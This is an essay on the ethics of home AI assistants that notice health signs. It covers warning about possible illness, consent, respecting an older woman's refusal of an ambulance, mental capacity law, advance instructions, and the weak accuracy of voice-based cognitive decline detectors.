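Living with someone creates a stronger duty than sitting next to them, because the person may come to rely on the assistant. Yom-Tov and Cherlow raise this risk for search engines. If people know that a search engine screens for illness, they may take the lack of a warning as a sign of health and put off seeing a doctor. Only about 16% of people searched for their symptoms before a diagnosis, so for most there would be little to detect. A home assistant would likewise miss any disease with no signs it could notice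 at home. If it offers to watch for health signs, it should also say what it can't notice.

The duty is weaker for an assistant, which has no medical licence. Moseley based the duty partly on the doctor's vocation of helping the sick, which an assistant doesn't share, and Ratzan limited it to people with medical knowledge. But people without a licence can be well placed to notice signs of illness. In *Assessing beauticians’ knowledge of cutaneous melanoma and willingness to contribute to melanoma surveillance*, Vollono, Paolino and colleagues (2020) point out that beauticians often see their clients more frequently than dermatologists or family doctors do, and that people miss about half of melanomas when they check their own skin.

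A beautician is therefore a better model for an assistant than a dermatologist is. The Skin Cancer Foundation advises workers such as massage therapists to mention a spot, say they aren't qualified to judge it, and offer a list of local dermatologists. They shouldn't diagnose or recommend a particular doctor.

*Reply to: From Unsolicited Medical Opinions to Viral Medical Discussions* (2024) concerns specialists who discuss strangers' symptoms online. It proposes discussing a stricter rule for doctors, a version of the Goldwater rule, under which a professional gives no opinion on someone they haven't examined. Applied to an assistant, such a rule would forbid saying "you have Parkinson's" but not "your left hand has been shaking".

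An assistant also answers to a company, which could use a warning to sell a worried man a monitoring subscription, or keep quiet to avoid being sued. *The unsolicited ominous diagnosis* advises doctors to refuse even a small thank-you gift, because Good Samaritan laws cover only unpaid help. The company's interest doesn't remove a duty to tell someone about a real danger, but it gives the listener a reason to doubt the warning. Warnings would be easier to believe if the company earned nothing from the appointments its assistant suggests.

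Scale matters most, because a doctor who misjudges a mole upsets one person, while a model that mistakes a stammer for cognitive decline could upset people who stammer in every home that has it. Correct findings can also do harm. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2022), Kathleen Kerr says that melanoma diagnoses have risen in the United States while deaths have stayed remarkably constant. She concludes that much of the rise is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Her argument assumes that treatment didn't improve much over the period.

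Because a home assistant is used in many homes, it has a weaker duty than a doctor to speak about doubtful signs, and the company that makes it has a duty to test it first. Scale also makes testing easier. Nobody tracks the warnings doctors give to strangers, but a company could follow up its assistants' warnings and measure how many were right.

### Five ways to tell someone

Yom-Tov and Cherlow asked how a search engine should tell users that their searches suggest an illness. Yom-Tov works for Microsoft, which runs a search engine, and Cherlow belongs to a rabbinical organisation. They compared five methods, and each has a rough equivalent in Case B.

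| Method | On a search engine | In Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A prominent warning on the screen | The assistant tells him unprompted |
| Altered results | More results that suggest the suspected illness | It steers its answers towards memory problems |
| Advertisement | An offer of a questionnaire, shown to people who search for a diagnosis | It offers a memory test when he asks about forgetting |
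| Consent at first use | Alerts stay off unless the user accepts them | It asks during set-up and stays silent unless he agrees |
| Dedicated service | People register to have their searches screened | He signs up for memory monitoring |

They would keep the notice for extreme situations, such as a search that shows someone intends to commit suicide. They think the three middle methods balance benefit and harm correctly, especially advertisements, because users can ignore them. The dedicated service is best for consent, but they expect few people to sign up, and most of those to be wealthier.

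In a home, the order should be different. Altered answers would be the worst method for the man in Case B, because he couldn't correct a suspicion nobody had told him about. The advertisement has a similar fault. Yom-Tov and Cherlow count a click as informed consent if the wording is appropriate, but the person who clicks may not know that software chose them because it flagged them as possibly ill.

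Asking for consent at first use works better in a home than on a search engine. Yom-Tov and Cherlow worry that it would burden people who browse privately, since the engine would treat them as new users each time. A home assistant usually serves the same few people for years, so it can ask each person once and check again occasionally. It should ask aloud and plainly, because in a sample of about 116 million search users, only 0.05% opened the terms of use in a month.

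The doctor on the bus can't find out whether the woman wants to hear about the spot without revealing that there is something to hear. An assistant can avoid this problem by asking the man on his first day with it, before it has noticed anything, whether he would want to know if his memory seemed to be getting worse and whether anyone else should be told. If his daughter sets up the speaker, the assistant still needs to ask him.

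## May it act when the person says no?

A person who agreed during set-up that an assistant could call for help may later refuse help. Suppose the woman in Case A is lying on her kitchen floor. The assistant asks if she is okay, and she answers, "Leave me alone, no ambulance."

When a woman says no, the case for overriding her depends heavily on her situation, even if her words are the same. She may be stretching her back and annoyed at the interruption. She may have broken her hip, know it, and want to wait for her son. She may have hit her head and not know where she is. Without her hearing aids, she may be answering a question she misheard.

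### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if an accident is only possible, he thought others should warn the person and let him decide whether to risk it. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

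The danger to the woman is uncertain and there is time to talk, so on Mill's view the assistant should warn her and then let her decide, unless she is delirious. A useful warning would tell her something she may not know, such as "You've been on the floor for ten minutes. If you hit your head, you could be bleeding without feeling it."

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into what is now called soft paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if it must step in temporarily to find out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese. If nobody can explain the danger to him, a soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but would let him cross once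 he understood it.

A call to a nurse could be a temporary step of this kind, because the nurse could find out whether the woman means what she says. An ambulance might also qualify, since she can still send the crew away. But if any refusal justified a check, she could never refuse the check. A soft paternalist therefore needs a specific reason to doubt her, such as slurred speech, and should choose the least intrusive check that would settle the doubt.

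Hard paternalists would sometimes override a choice that is both informed and voluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives the basic argument that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. If the woman refuses because she hates fuss, and then dies of a bleed that a hospital could have treated, an hour of unwanted company would have been much less bad for her than dying.

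Gerald Dworkin, in an essay also called *Paternalism*, reads Mill as making two arguments against interference. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which Dworkin thinks creates only a presumption against it. The other is that free choice has value in itself, but Dworkin argues that even this leaves room for some paternalism. If the woman dies tonight, she will make no more choices, so saving her could protect her freedom in the long run.

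The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism under seven conditions and answers several standard objections, including that each person is the best judge of their own good. This objection is harder to answer when an assistant overrides someone's refusal than when a daughter does, because a daughter may know that her mother would rather die at home than repeat last winter's hospital stay.

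In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress work from four principles, none of which automatically outranks the others: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, beneficence and justice. They accept that beneficence can sometimes justify restricting an autonomous choice, roughly when the harm is serious and preventable, the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, and nothing less restrictive would work. The woman's case fails the last condition if her son next door could look in.

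Pope reads Beauchamp and Childress as defending only individual acts of hard paternalism, not policies. A nurse who overrides one patient can consider that patient's life and reasons. A rule in an assistant's software applies in every home that uses the assistant, so it is a policy even when it looks like a single decision. Beauchamp and Childress's argument therefore gives little support to an assistant that overrides clear refusals by default.

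### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about the "dignity of risk" in a 1972 essay. He argued that carers who remove every danger from someone's life also take away ordinary experiences and treat the person as less than an adult. The idea has since spread to elder care.

For older people, the risk is often a fall at home. Felber, Tian and colleagues (2023) note in *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a review of 156 papers, that many would rather accept that risk than move into a care home. A woman who refuses an ambulance may worry that once she is in hospital, somebody will decide she can't go home. That worry is reasonable, given how many people in the Cambridge study moved into care after lying on the floor for a long time.

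The dignity of risk is a stronger argument when the risk comes with something the person values, such as walking to the shops alone. Few people value being left on a cold floor, so the argument gives more support to refusing hospital than to refusing all help. The assistant could offer her less drastic help than an ambulance, such as a visit from her son or a call with a nurse.

### Can she make this decision?

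Unless one accepts hard paternalism, much depends on whether the woman has decision-making capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which sets the test in England and Wales, everyone aged 16 or over counts as having capacity unless someone shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Before treating her as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her do so, which here could mean finding her hearing aids. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity.

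Capacity applies to one decision at one time. The woman may be able to choose her lunch but not to weigh the risks of a head injury, and a decision that is beyond her tonight may be within her power tomorrow. She lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, even a brief one, leaves her unable to do any of the following:

| Ability | What a paramedic might ask | What might give an assistant grounds for doubt |
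|---|---|---|
| Understand the relevant information | "What do you think has happened?" | She says she is in bed |
| Retain it long enough to decide | "What did I say about your head?" | She asks the same thing a minute later |
| Use or weigh it | "What worries you about going in?" | She says an ambulance would wake her husband, who died years ago |
| Communicate a decision | "Squeeze my hand for yes" | Her answers fade or stop making sense |

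Anyone who cares for her without her consent must take reasonable steps to check her capacity. They must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that their actions are in her best interests, and they must consider whether something less restrictive would work.

A home assistant can't make this assessment reliably. Through a microphone, deafness, a strong accent or a speech disorder can sound like confusion, while a woman who is bleeding internally may sound perfectly sensible. The assessment also requires a conversation, and the person has just asked to be left alone. Her refusal to explain herself doesn't show that she can't decide.

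The assistant has one advantage over a paramedic meeting her for the first time. It has heard her speak every day, so it may notice that she normally talks in full sentences and tonight is slurring single words. This change is a reason to bring in someone who can assess her, starting with a phone call if there is time, but it isn't enough to conclude that her refusal doesn't count.

### A framework that puts autonomy first

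Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, wrote an ethical framework for a home robot called Care-O-bot. A European project, ACCOMPANY, was adapting the robot for frail older people who live alone. The framework has six values:

- Autonomy is being able to set one's own goals and choose how to pursue them.
- Independence is being able to carry out those choices without other people's permission, help or resources.
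- Enablement is having the means to do so.
- Safety is being able to avoid pain and harm.
- Privacy is being able to act unobserved.
- Social connectedness is regular contact with friends and family, and safe contact with new people.

When these values conflict, autonomy normally takes priority. Sorell and Draper argue that middle-aged adults have the right to take risks and make mistakes, and that people don't lose this right just by getting older. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her. They even suggest that users might decide what counts as an emergency. A sensor would alert the user, who would choose whether to raise the alarm.

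They also allow exceptions for threats to life or physical well-being, and accept that a robot may sometimes report a fall against the person's wishes, though they don't say exactly when. They argue that the threshold must be high, or concern for safety would undermine autonomy entirely. It is hard to tell whether the woman in Case A meets that threshold, because a fall at 82 could cause a bruise or a fatal bleed.

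Sorell and Draper also discuss a person who tells a robot to drop them from a balcony. The robot should refuse, because it normally couldn't tell whether the person was competent to make the request. That uncertainty is a weaker reason to do something the person has refused, such as calling an ambulance, because the call sends strangers to their home, while refusing to drop someone leaves them where they were.

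Critics who stress dependence argue that the woman's risks aren't hers alone. If she lies on the floor all night and gets pneumonia, her son may spend the next month nursing her. On this view, the more she relies on others, the less freedom she should have to take such risks. Sorell and Draper reply that the burden of proof lies with the carers. They add that their framework is for people with moderate physical disability and nearly intact thinking, which leaves the question open for those who need the most care.

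The framework also faces an objection about surveillance, since a robot has to keep watching a person to know whether her refusal is still safe to respect. Sorell and Draper answer that home monitoring, unlike state surveillance, is for the person's benefit and needs her consent. This answer is weaker once she has told the robot to leave her alone. Professionals also disagree about such requests. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, describe an earlier study of a bathroom fall-detection camera, in which medical staff gave weight to the older person's dignity and to a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to observe.

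### What people want

Draper and Sorell (2016) then took the framework to the people it was meant for. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers. One story the groups discussed is close to Case A. Louis, aged 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with his robot's help. Recently he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he refuses.

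Participants generally put autonomy first, but in every group the predominant view was that the robot should summon help whatever Louis wanted. Most would give him time to get up first, and one paid carer suggested ten minutes. Louis could choose whom the robot told, but it had to tell someone. Some participants found it absurd that a robot carer would be in the room and do nothing.

This is evidence against letting people switch off every alert, but it is less relevant to the woman on the floor. Louis refused a setting in advance because he usually gets up by himself. Nobody asked the groups about a man who is on the floor, understands the danger and still says no. Participants were also judging somebody else's life, and Draper and Sorell didn't count how many held each view.

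Zhong and Schmiedel studied milder refusals. They interviewed 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders at one nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Everyone agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to go, but all the groups except the residents wanted it to try some persuasion first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice.

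Autonomy therefore outranked care, although participants mentioned it less often than competence, trust or safety. But one caregiver said "safety comes first" when residents who can't judge the danger want to walk back to their rooms alone. Missing a therapy session is also much less serious than lying injured on the floor, so the study can't show what the same people would want in an emergency.

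An assistant could still use the finding about persuasion by giving the woman one new reason to accept help and offering one smaller form of it, then stopping. Some of Draper and Sorell's participants worried that a robot, which never tires, could wear a person down into giving in, which they regarded as coercion.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties about robotic drawers and a cart that carries things. The participants often wanted the system to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, but they welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full. The study supports check-ins, but four interviews about furniture are weak evidence about when to call an ambulance, and they can't settle what the system should do when the person answers no.

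In the Dutch survey, Van den Beuken and colleagues asked people about using automatic calls for their own cardiac arrests. About 90% of both smartwatch owners and patients at higher risk were interested, about one person in 20 didn't want to use the technology, and others were undecided. The main reason for holding back was a wish not to be resuscitated, even among the watch owners, whose average age was 49. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that only very old or very ill people would refuse.

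Other research asks people with memory loss what they would choose. Clara Berridge of the University of Washington developed Let's Talk Tech, a web tool that explains the devices used in dementia care to a person with early dementia and a relative or friend, and records the person's choices for later. In a pilot (Berridge, 2024, *Let's Talk Tech*), 29 pairs, or 88% of those recruited, completed all of it. Afterwards, the relatives and friends knew more about what the person wanted. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in this earlier work wanted to share the records of their choices with their wider care networks. But someone may be happy for the whole family to read "no cameras in the bedroom" and still not want them to see any sensor data.

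### Instructions given in advance

In an advance instruction, a person who is well tells the assistant what to do in a later situation. This is the main proposed answer to refusals because the assistant can follow what the person said instead of guessing what they would want. Draper and Sorell's participants often settled disputes by imagining such an agreement and holding the user to it. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (2024), a review of 25 publications on robots that coach older people about their health, recommends advance directives, a proxy who can consent for the person, and regular renewal of consent.

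The woman in Case A might give these instructions:

| If this happens | Do this |
|---|---|
| I'm on the floor and say I'm fine | Ask again after 5 minutes. If I'm still there after 20, ring my son |
| I refuse an ambulance and sound like myself | Ring my son and let him talk to me. Don't call an ambulance |
| I refuse, but I'm slurring or don't know where I am | Call an ambulance, even if I say no |
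| I refuse and later stop answering | Call an ambulance, then my son |
| I don't answer at all | Flash the lights and ask again, then call an ambulance |
| Someone else is on the floor | Ignore this list and use the standard settings |

The third instruction is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. If the assistant calls an ambulance over her slurred objections, it is following a choice she made when she could think clearly.

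Choosing the settings herself also affects how much control she feels. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rate how much control they would feel over different household robots, on a five-point scale. Compared with a robot the user steers directly, a robot acting by itself was rated about 0.9 points lower if it followed the user's own program and about 1.9 points lower if it followed the manufacturer's. All the participants were under 35, so older people might answer differently, and nobody used a robot at home for the study.

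Draper and Sorell recommend explaining what the robot can do, asking which functions the person wants, and letting them try living with and without it. The woman's trial could include a rehearsal in which she lies on the floor, refuses help, and hears her son's phone ring. She might then decide that 20 minutes is too long, or that she would rather the assistant rang a neighbour.

However, a spoken setting has limited legal force. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. If the woman tells her speaker she doesn't want resuscitation, she still needs this document, and the assistant should be able to tell an ambulance crew where it is.

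### Changed minds

Under the Mental Capacity Act, people who still have capacity can withdraw an advance refusal at any time, and they don't have to do it in writing. An assistant should likewise follow the woman's latest clear wish over an older one. If she once said "never call an ambulance" and now shouts for one, the assistant should call one.

The Ulysses contract is more difficult, because it works only if the assistant ignores her current refusal. She should therefore name the signs that trigger it, so that the assistant can't treat the refusal itself as proof of confusion. Even then the assistant will sometimes be wrong. She might be slurring because of two glasses of wine or a dentist's injection, and the assistant would call an ambulance although she knew exactly what she was saying.

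Some changes of mind don't last. After a false alarm at three in the morning, the person might tell the assistant never to contact anyone again. It should obey that night and ask the next day whether they meant it permanently.

A refusal can also become outdated within an hour. If the woman says no at ten o'clock and stops responding at half past, she may have refused because she expected to get up. Under the Act, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person didn't foresee the current circumstances and would have decided differently if she had. The fourth instruction in the woman's list covers this case. Without such an instruction, the assistant should treat her silence as a new health sign.

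### Settings chosen by relatives

When a relative sets up the device, the person it watches may never see the settings. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is hard to avoid. A person setting up an assistant to make up for their failing memory and planning has to anticipate and plan for future needs, which takes the same abilities that are failing. Relatives can help, but some people find that intrusive.

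It is also easy to leave the person out of decisions too soon. Berridge and Turner (2024), in *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, say many people wrongly assume that people with mild to moderate dementia can't or don't want to take part in decisions about their care. The assistant could read each setting aloud to the woman, ask if she agrees, and record who chose it. If her son has set the assistant to call an ambulance after every fall and she objects while she has capacity, her choice should override his.

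The person's agreement may not be entirely free. One paid carer in Draper and Sorell's study would tell Louis that without fall alerts, the carers could no longer support him at home. Carers can reasonably set conditions on their own work, but a man who accepts an alarm to avoid a care home has agreed under pressure. The condition should at least be narrow. One older participant thought Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about falls he couldn't get up from, but not about his private life.

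### Visitors who never agreed

The assistant has to identify who has collapsed before it applies one person's refusal. If the woman has told it not to call an ambulance and her visiting sister collapses in the kitchen, following that instruction could kill someone who never gave it. ACCOMPANY aimed to have its robot distinguish the user from visitors, but a thud from another room isn't enough to tell who fell. When the assistant is unsure who it is, it should use the standard settings.

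Visitors also lose some privacy, and may lose more if the assistant identifies them, because it needs to recognise a voice or a face. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025) were very concerned about whom in the home to include in data collection. A spoken notice and an easy way to pause monitoring would help. Draper and Sorell suggest letting users interrupt monitoring for short, clearly defined periods, but warn that an abusive carer could force someone to use the pause. An automatic restart would reduce that danger but not remove it.

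### When capacity may be gone

Suppose the woman develops dementia, and five years after writing her list she falls and screams at the assistant not to let anyone in. Scholars disagree about how far her earlier wishes should bind her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald) argued that the wishes a person had while competent should govern, because they express what she thought her life was about. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied that the decision affects the person as she is now, and that her present comfort and fears may matter more than values she no longer remembers.

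Under the Mental Capacity Act, someone deciding in her best interests must consider both her past wishes, especially written ones, and her present wishes and feelings. To do this, they must judge what she is afraid of and how badly she is hurt, which the assistant is poorly placed to do. Her instruction to call despite a confused refusal is a good reason to get help, but not necessarily to send strangers first. If she is talking and breathing normally, her son could come in and sit on the floor with her while a nurse listens by phone. If she is bleeding heavily or struggling to breathe, the assistant should call an ambulance at once and tell the crew that she is frightened and has dementia.

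## Should it say that it suspects cognitive decline?

An assistant that has listened to the man in Case B for four months can be confident that he repeats himself, but it can't be sure why. Software that infers cognitive decline from speech is wrong too often to establish whether he has it, and researchers haven't shown that screening people for decline improves their lives. There is still a good case for telling him what the assistant has noticed, because some of the possible causes are treatable and missed bills matter whatever the cause.

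### How voice commands become evidence

Researchers who study speech at home mostly look for mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that doesn't yet stop someone living independently. They usually define it as a score below 26 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test. Software converts each person's voice commands into numbers, called features, that it can compare between people. Some features describe sound, such as pitch and the length of pauses. Others describe vocabulary and grammar, or habits such as repeating a request or giving up after a failed one.

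*Evaluating Voice-Assistant Commands for Dementia Detection* (Liang, Batsis and colleagues, 2022) extracted 163 features from commands that 40 people aged 65 or over gave to Amazon's Alexa under controlled conditions. Models that combined the features distinguished people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people with 68% accuracy. Models that used a selected subset reached 80% to 90%, but picking the best of 163 features with only 40 people can make a model look more accurate than it is. Another model estimated scores on the MoCA, a cognitive screening test, with a typical error of 3.5 points, enough to put a healthy person who scores 28 below the cutoff.

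Reading a command aloud takes little thought, so Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Multimodal Features of Spontaneous Voice Assistant Commands*, had 35 people make up their own commands from prompts such as "check weather". The best type of classifier was right about cognitive decline 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for commands that the same people read. Everyday speech might therefore reveal more than scripts do, though Lin and colleagues warn that people at home tend to repeat a few familiar commands. The accuracy may also be inflated, because the data came from 243 interviews with the same 35 people, and they don't say whether they used any person's interviews for both training and testing. If they did, the classifier could have done well partly by recognising voices.

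*Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 of these 35 people at home for 18 months. Each gave Alexa about 47 commands a week. At the start, eight of the 15 had MoCA scores in the MCI range. A large language model summarised possible signs of MCI in each month's transcripts. It helped revise its own instructions over three rounds by predicting who had MCI and suggesting edits based on its mistakes. A second model turned the recordings into numbers that capture pitch, rhythm and pauses. A third used month-to-month changes in the summaries and these numbers to classify each person as having MCI or not.

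Qi and colleagues tested the system on 15 people, each time training it on 14 and having it classify the one left out. It was right 73.8% of the time, or for about 11 of the 15. Calling everyone impaired would have been right for eight. With so few people, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The 73.8% was also the best of 34 results in the same comparison, so it is probably partly due to luck.

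Each person in the study had one label, from the first assessment, so the system was learning to tell people who already had MCI from people who didn't. The study didn't test whether the system can notice someone getting worse, and Case B depends on a change in one man.

Some of the signs the language model picked out resemble Case B, such as asking for the same information again after an immediate answer, or making three or more identical requests within 30 seconds. Others have ordinary explanations. For example, someone whose commands for a day are all about alarms, lights and volume may have bought the speaker for those purposes.

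Companies are planning products without waiting for this evidence. Samsung demonstrated its software for flagging cognitive decline before it announced a study of which signals predict that decline.

### When the speaker mishears

A request may fail more because of the device than because of the person. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading 29 Alexa commands. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

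| Group | People | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 30 | About 0.12 |
| MCI | 28 | About 0.14 |
| Dementia | 25 | About 0.32 |

The difference between people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and people with normal cognition could easily be due to chance. For people with dementia, the software got roughly one word in three wrong, and it did especially badly with commands that control devices, such as turning on a light. Cohn and colleagues used two fairly small versions of the speech recogniser Whisper. The larger one narrowed the gap, so newer software may do better. But Cohn and colleagues expect spontaneous speech to be harder to recognise than reading aloud, and they had to leave out two people with dementia who struggled to say the wake word.

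These errors can create false health signs. If the man says "turn off the lamp" three times in half a minute, he may have forgotten the first two, or the lamp may still be on. Qi and colleagues removed commands that Alexa reported it couldn't understand, but that doesn't catch commands it misheard and carried out wrongly. Their list of signs includes "turn off the rock" as a command that doesn't fit its context. That could be a word-finding problem, a transcription error, or a sensible request to stop playing rock music.

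Recognition errors can still be informative, and Liang and colleagues found that features based on them were among the most useful. But recognisers make more errors with some accents and dialects, as Cohn and colleagues point out, so a detector that relies on failed requests could flag people for how they have always spoken. Comparing the man with himself four months ago removes most of that problem, since his accent won't have changed. New dentures or moving the speaker might still cause recognition errors. It would be safer to count a repeated question only if the assistant had heard it correctly and answered it the first time.

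### What a flag would mean

The best recent figures come from clinics. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) describes a study that trained software on recordings of 787 older adults talking to their doctors, then tested it on 179 other patients, using only the sound of their speech. Sensitivity was 68.2% and specificity 63.6%, according to Medical Dialogues' *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment*.

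To see what this would mean at home, take a base rate from Northern Ireland. Among 1,037 people aged 65 and over, *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* classified 15.8% as having MCI and 6.2% as having dementia. Leaving out those with dementia, about 168 people in every 1,000 have MCI. If home software performed as well as the clinic software, the results would be:

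| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 115 | 53 | 168 |
| No MCI | 303 | 529 | 832 |
| Total | 418 | 582 | 1,000 |

Of every 418 people flagged, 115 would have MCI, a positive predictive value of about 27%. A flag therefore raises the chance of MCI from 17% to 27%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 9%. The software would flag more than four people in ten and be wrong about most of them. For 80% of flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 97%.

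The result also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows precisely. The clinic researchers estimated that only 16% of flags would be right if one patient in ten were impaired. If three in ten were impaired, about 45% would be right. Published estimates of MCI span that range. *Prevalence Estimation of Dementia/Alzheimer’s Disease Using Health and Retirement Study Database* found that 23% of people in an American survey had test scores at the level of MCI. *Harmonized prevalence estimates of dementia in Europe vary strongly with childhood education* gives figures from about 17% in Germany to 31% in Portugal. For Hungary, it gives 23.5% by one method and 9.6% by another, using the same people's survey data.

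Even a correct flag is a poor predictor of how a person's cognition will change. In one systematic review, 32% of people with MCI developed dementia within five years, while other studies found that 10% to 40% returned to normal cognition within four or five years. At those rates, about 37 of the 115 people with a correct flag would have dementia five years later, and 12 to 46 would have recovered.

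The man in Case B is more likely to be impaired than a typical flagged person, because he is also missing bills and losing his place in familiar recipes. Nobody has measured how much more likely, or how often depression or bad sleep causes a combination of signs like his.

### Does finding out help?

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel whose grades determine which preventive services most American insurers must cover without a copay. Its *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of cognitive screening against the harms for people aged 65 and over with no recognised symptoms. The panel therefore recommended neither for nor against screening, and that is still its position. An update is in progress but may take a while. In November 2026 the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 and considered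 drafts on cervical cancer, alcohol, and depression around childbirth, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

The 2020 review found only one trial that compared screening with no screening, IU-CHOICE, which had 4,005 participants. Over a year, screening made no difference to quality of life, use of health care or planning for future care. But 66% of the people who screened positive refused a diagnostic assessment, so most of them missed any help a diagnosis might have brought. The trial was also missing 42% of its quality-of-life data at 12 months.

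Screening didn't increase depression or anxiety in the trial, which is mildly reassuring. But the screened group's averages include people who got good news, so they could hide distress among those who didn't. Benjamin Bensadon, a professor of geriatric medicine quoted in Advisory Board (2020), warned that a positive result can leave someone wary about their memory for the rest of their life. Some studies of people who know they have a diagnosis found more stress and depression, while others found no such link.

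HealthDay's *AI-Driven Method IDs Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial in nine clinics, with 5,325 patients, that combined a questionnaire with a machine-learning algorithm to raise the yearly rate of new dementia diagnoses. The approach found cases without taking up doctors' time. But the man needs to know whether people who are diagnosed earlier live better, and a count of diagnoses can't show that.

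By the threshold formula, a warning that is right 27% of the time is worth giving only if a correct warning does at least 2.6 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. None of these trials shows that the benefit is that large relative to the harm.

This doesn't mean the assistant should ignore the man's unpaid bills. The Task Force is uncertain about screening people without recognised symptoms. When a patient, relative or doctor notices signs and follows them up, the Task Force doesn't count that as screening, and it tells clinicians to stay alert for such signs. An assistant that runs every user's voice through a detector is screening, but one that notices a second unpaid electricity bill is closer to a daughter noticing it on a visit. The man can also check the bill himself, but he can't check a claim about the length of his pauses.

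### Have new drugs and blood tests changed the answer?

The older dementia drugs gave people little reason to hurry to get a diagnosis. In the trials that USPSTF reviewed, they improved scores by 1 to 2.5 points on a 70-point scale, too little for most patients to notice, and four trials in people with MCI found no improvement in overall cognition.

Lecanemab and donanemab, two newer antibody drugs, remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In lecanemab's main trial, people with early Alzheimer's who took it for 18 months declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo. About one in eight of those taking it had brain swelling that showed up on scans. The benefit is small, but the drugs are only for the early stages, so a man who waits two years to see a doctor may no longer qualify.

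Blood tests make it easier to find out who might have Alzheimer's. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first one in May 2025, for people aged 55 and over who already have signs of the disease. A letter to Congress on the National Consumers League (2026) website asks for a law that would let Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, cover blood tests as screening. It argues that the brain changes of Alzheimer's can begin 20 years before symptoms. That long gap is also a reason for caution, since someone who tests positive at 60 might die of something else at 80 without developing symptoms.

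The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force will consider the antibody drugs in its update. Its research plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), excludes blood tests as screening instruments. It also excludes reports from people who know the patient, so the update probably won't settle whether an assistant's observations are useful.

Overall, these developments make it somewhat more valuable for the man to see a doctor soon, but they don't help the assistant tell Alzheimer's from a bad month.

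### Causes that a doctor can treat

The strongest reason to speak is that the cause may not be dementia. The US Preventive Services Task Force lists finding and treating reversible causes as a possible benefit of early detection, though it says no trial has clearly demonstrated any of the benefits it lists. Sleeping pills, bladder medicines, depression, an underactive thyroid and too little vitamin B12 can all cloud someone's thinking. A doctor can check for most of these by talking with the person, reviewing their medicines and testing their blood.

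Dementia usually develops over months or years. If the man were fine on Monday and confused by Wednesday, an infection or a new drug would be a more likely cause, and he might need a doctor that day. An assistant should therefore act faster on a sudden change, even though it looks less like dementia. A detector that averages a month of commands, as Cog-TiPRO does, could detect such a change too late to help.

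### What a warning can cost him

A man who hears that he may have dementia might lose sleep, stop seeing friends, or treat every lost key as a symptom. According to the US Preventive Services Task Force, half to three quarters of adults already have at least minor concerns about their memory, so many would be ready to believe a mistaken warning.

Other losses depend on who else finds out. The Task Force's 2025 plan lists insurance, driving and independence as things a label can put at risk. He could lose his licence after a dementia diagnosis, and without it he may no longer be able to shop or visit anyone. His children may want to take over his bank account as a precaution, or start sending him brochures for care homes. These steps would be sensible for some people with dementia, but a serious injustice to a man whose symptoms came from his new bladder medicine.

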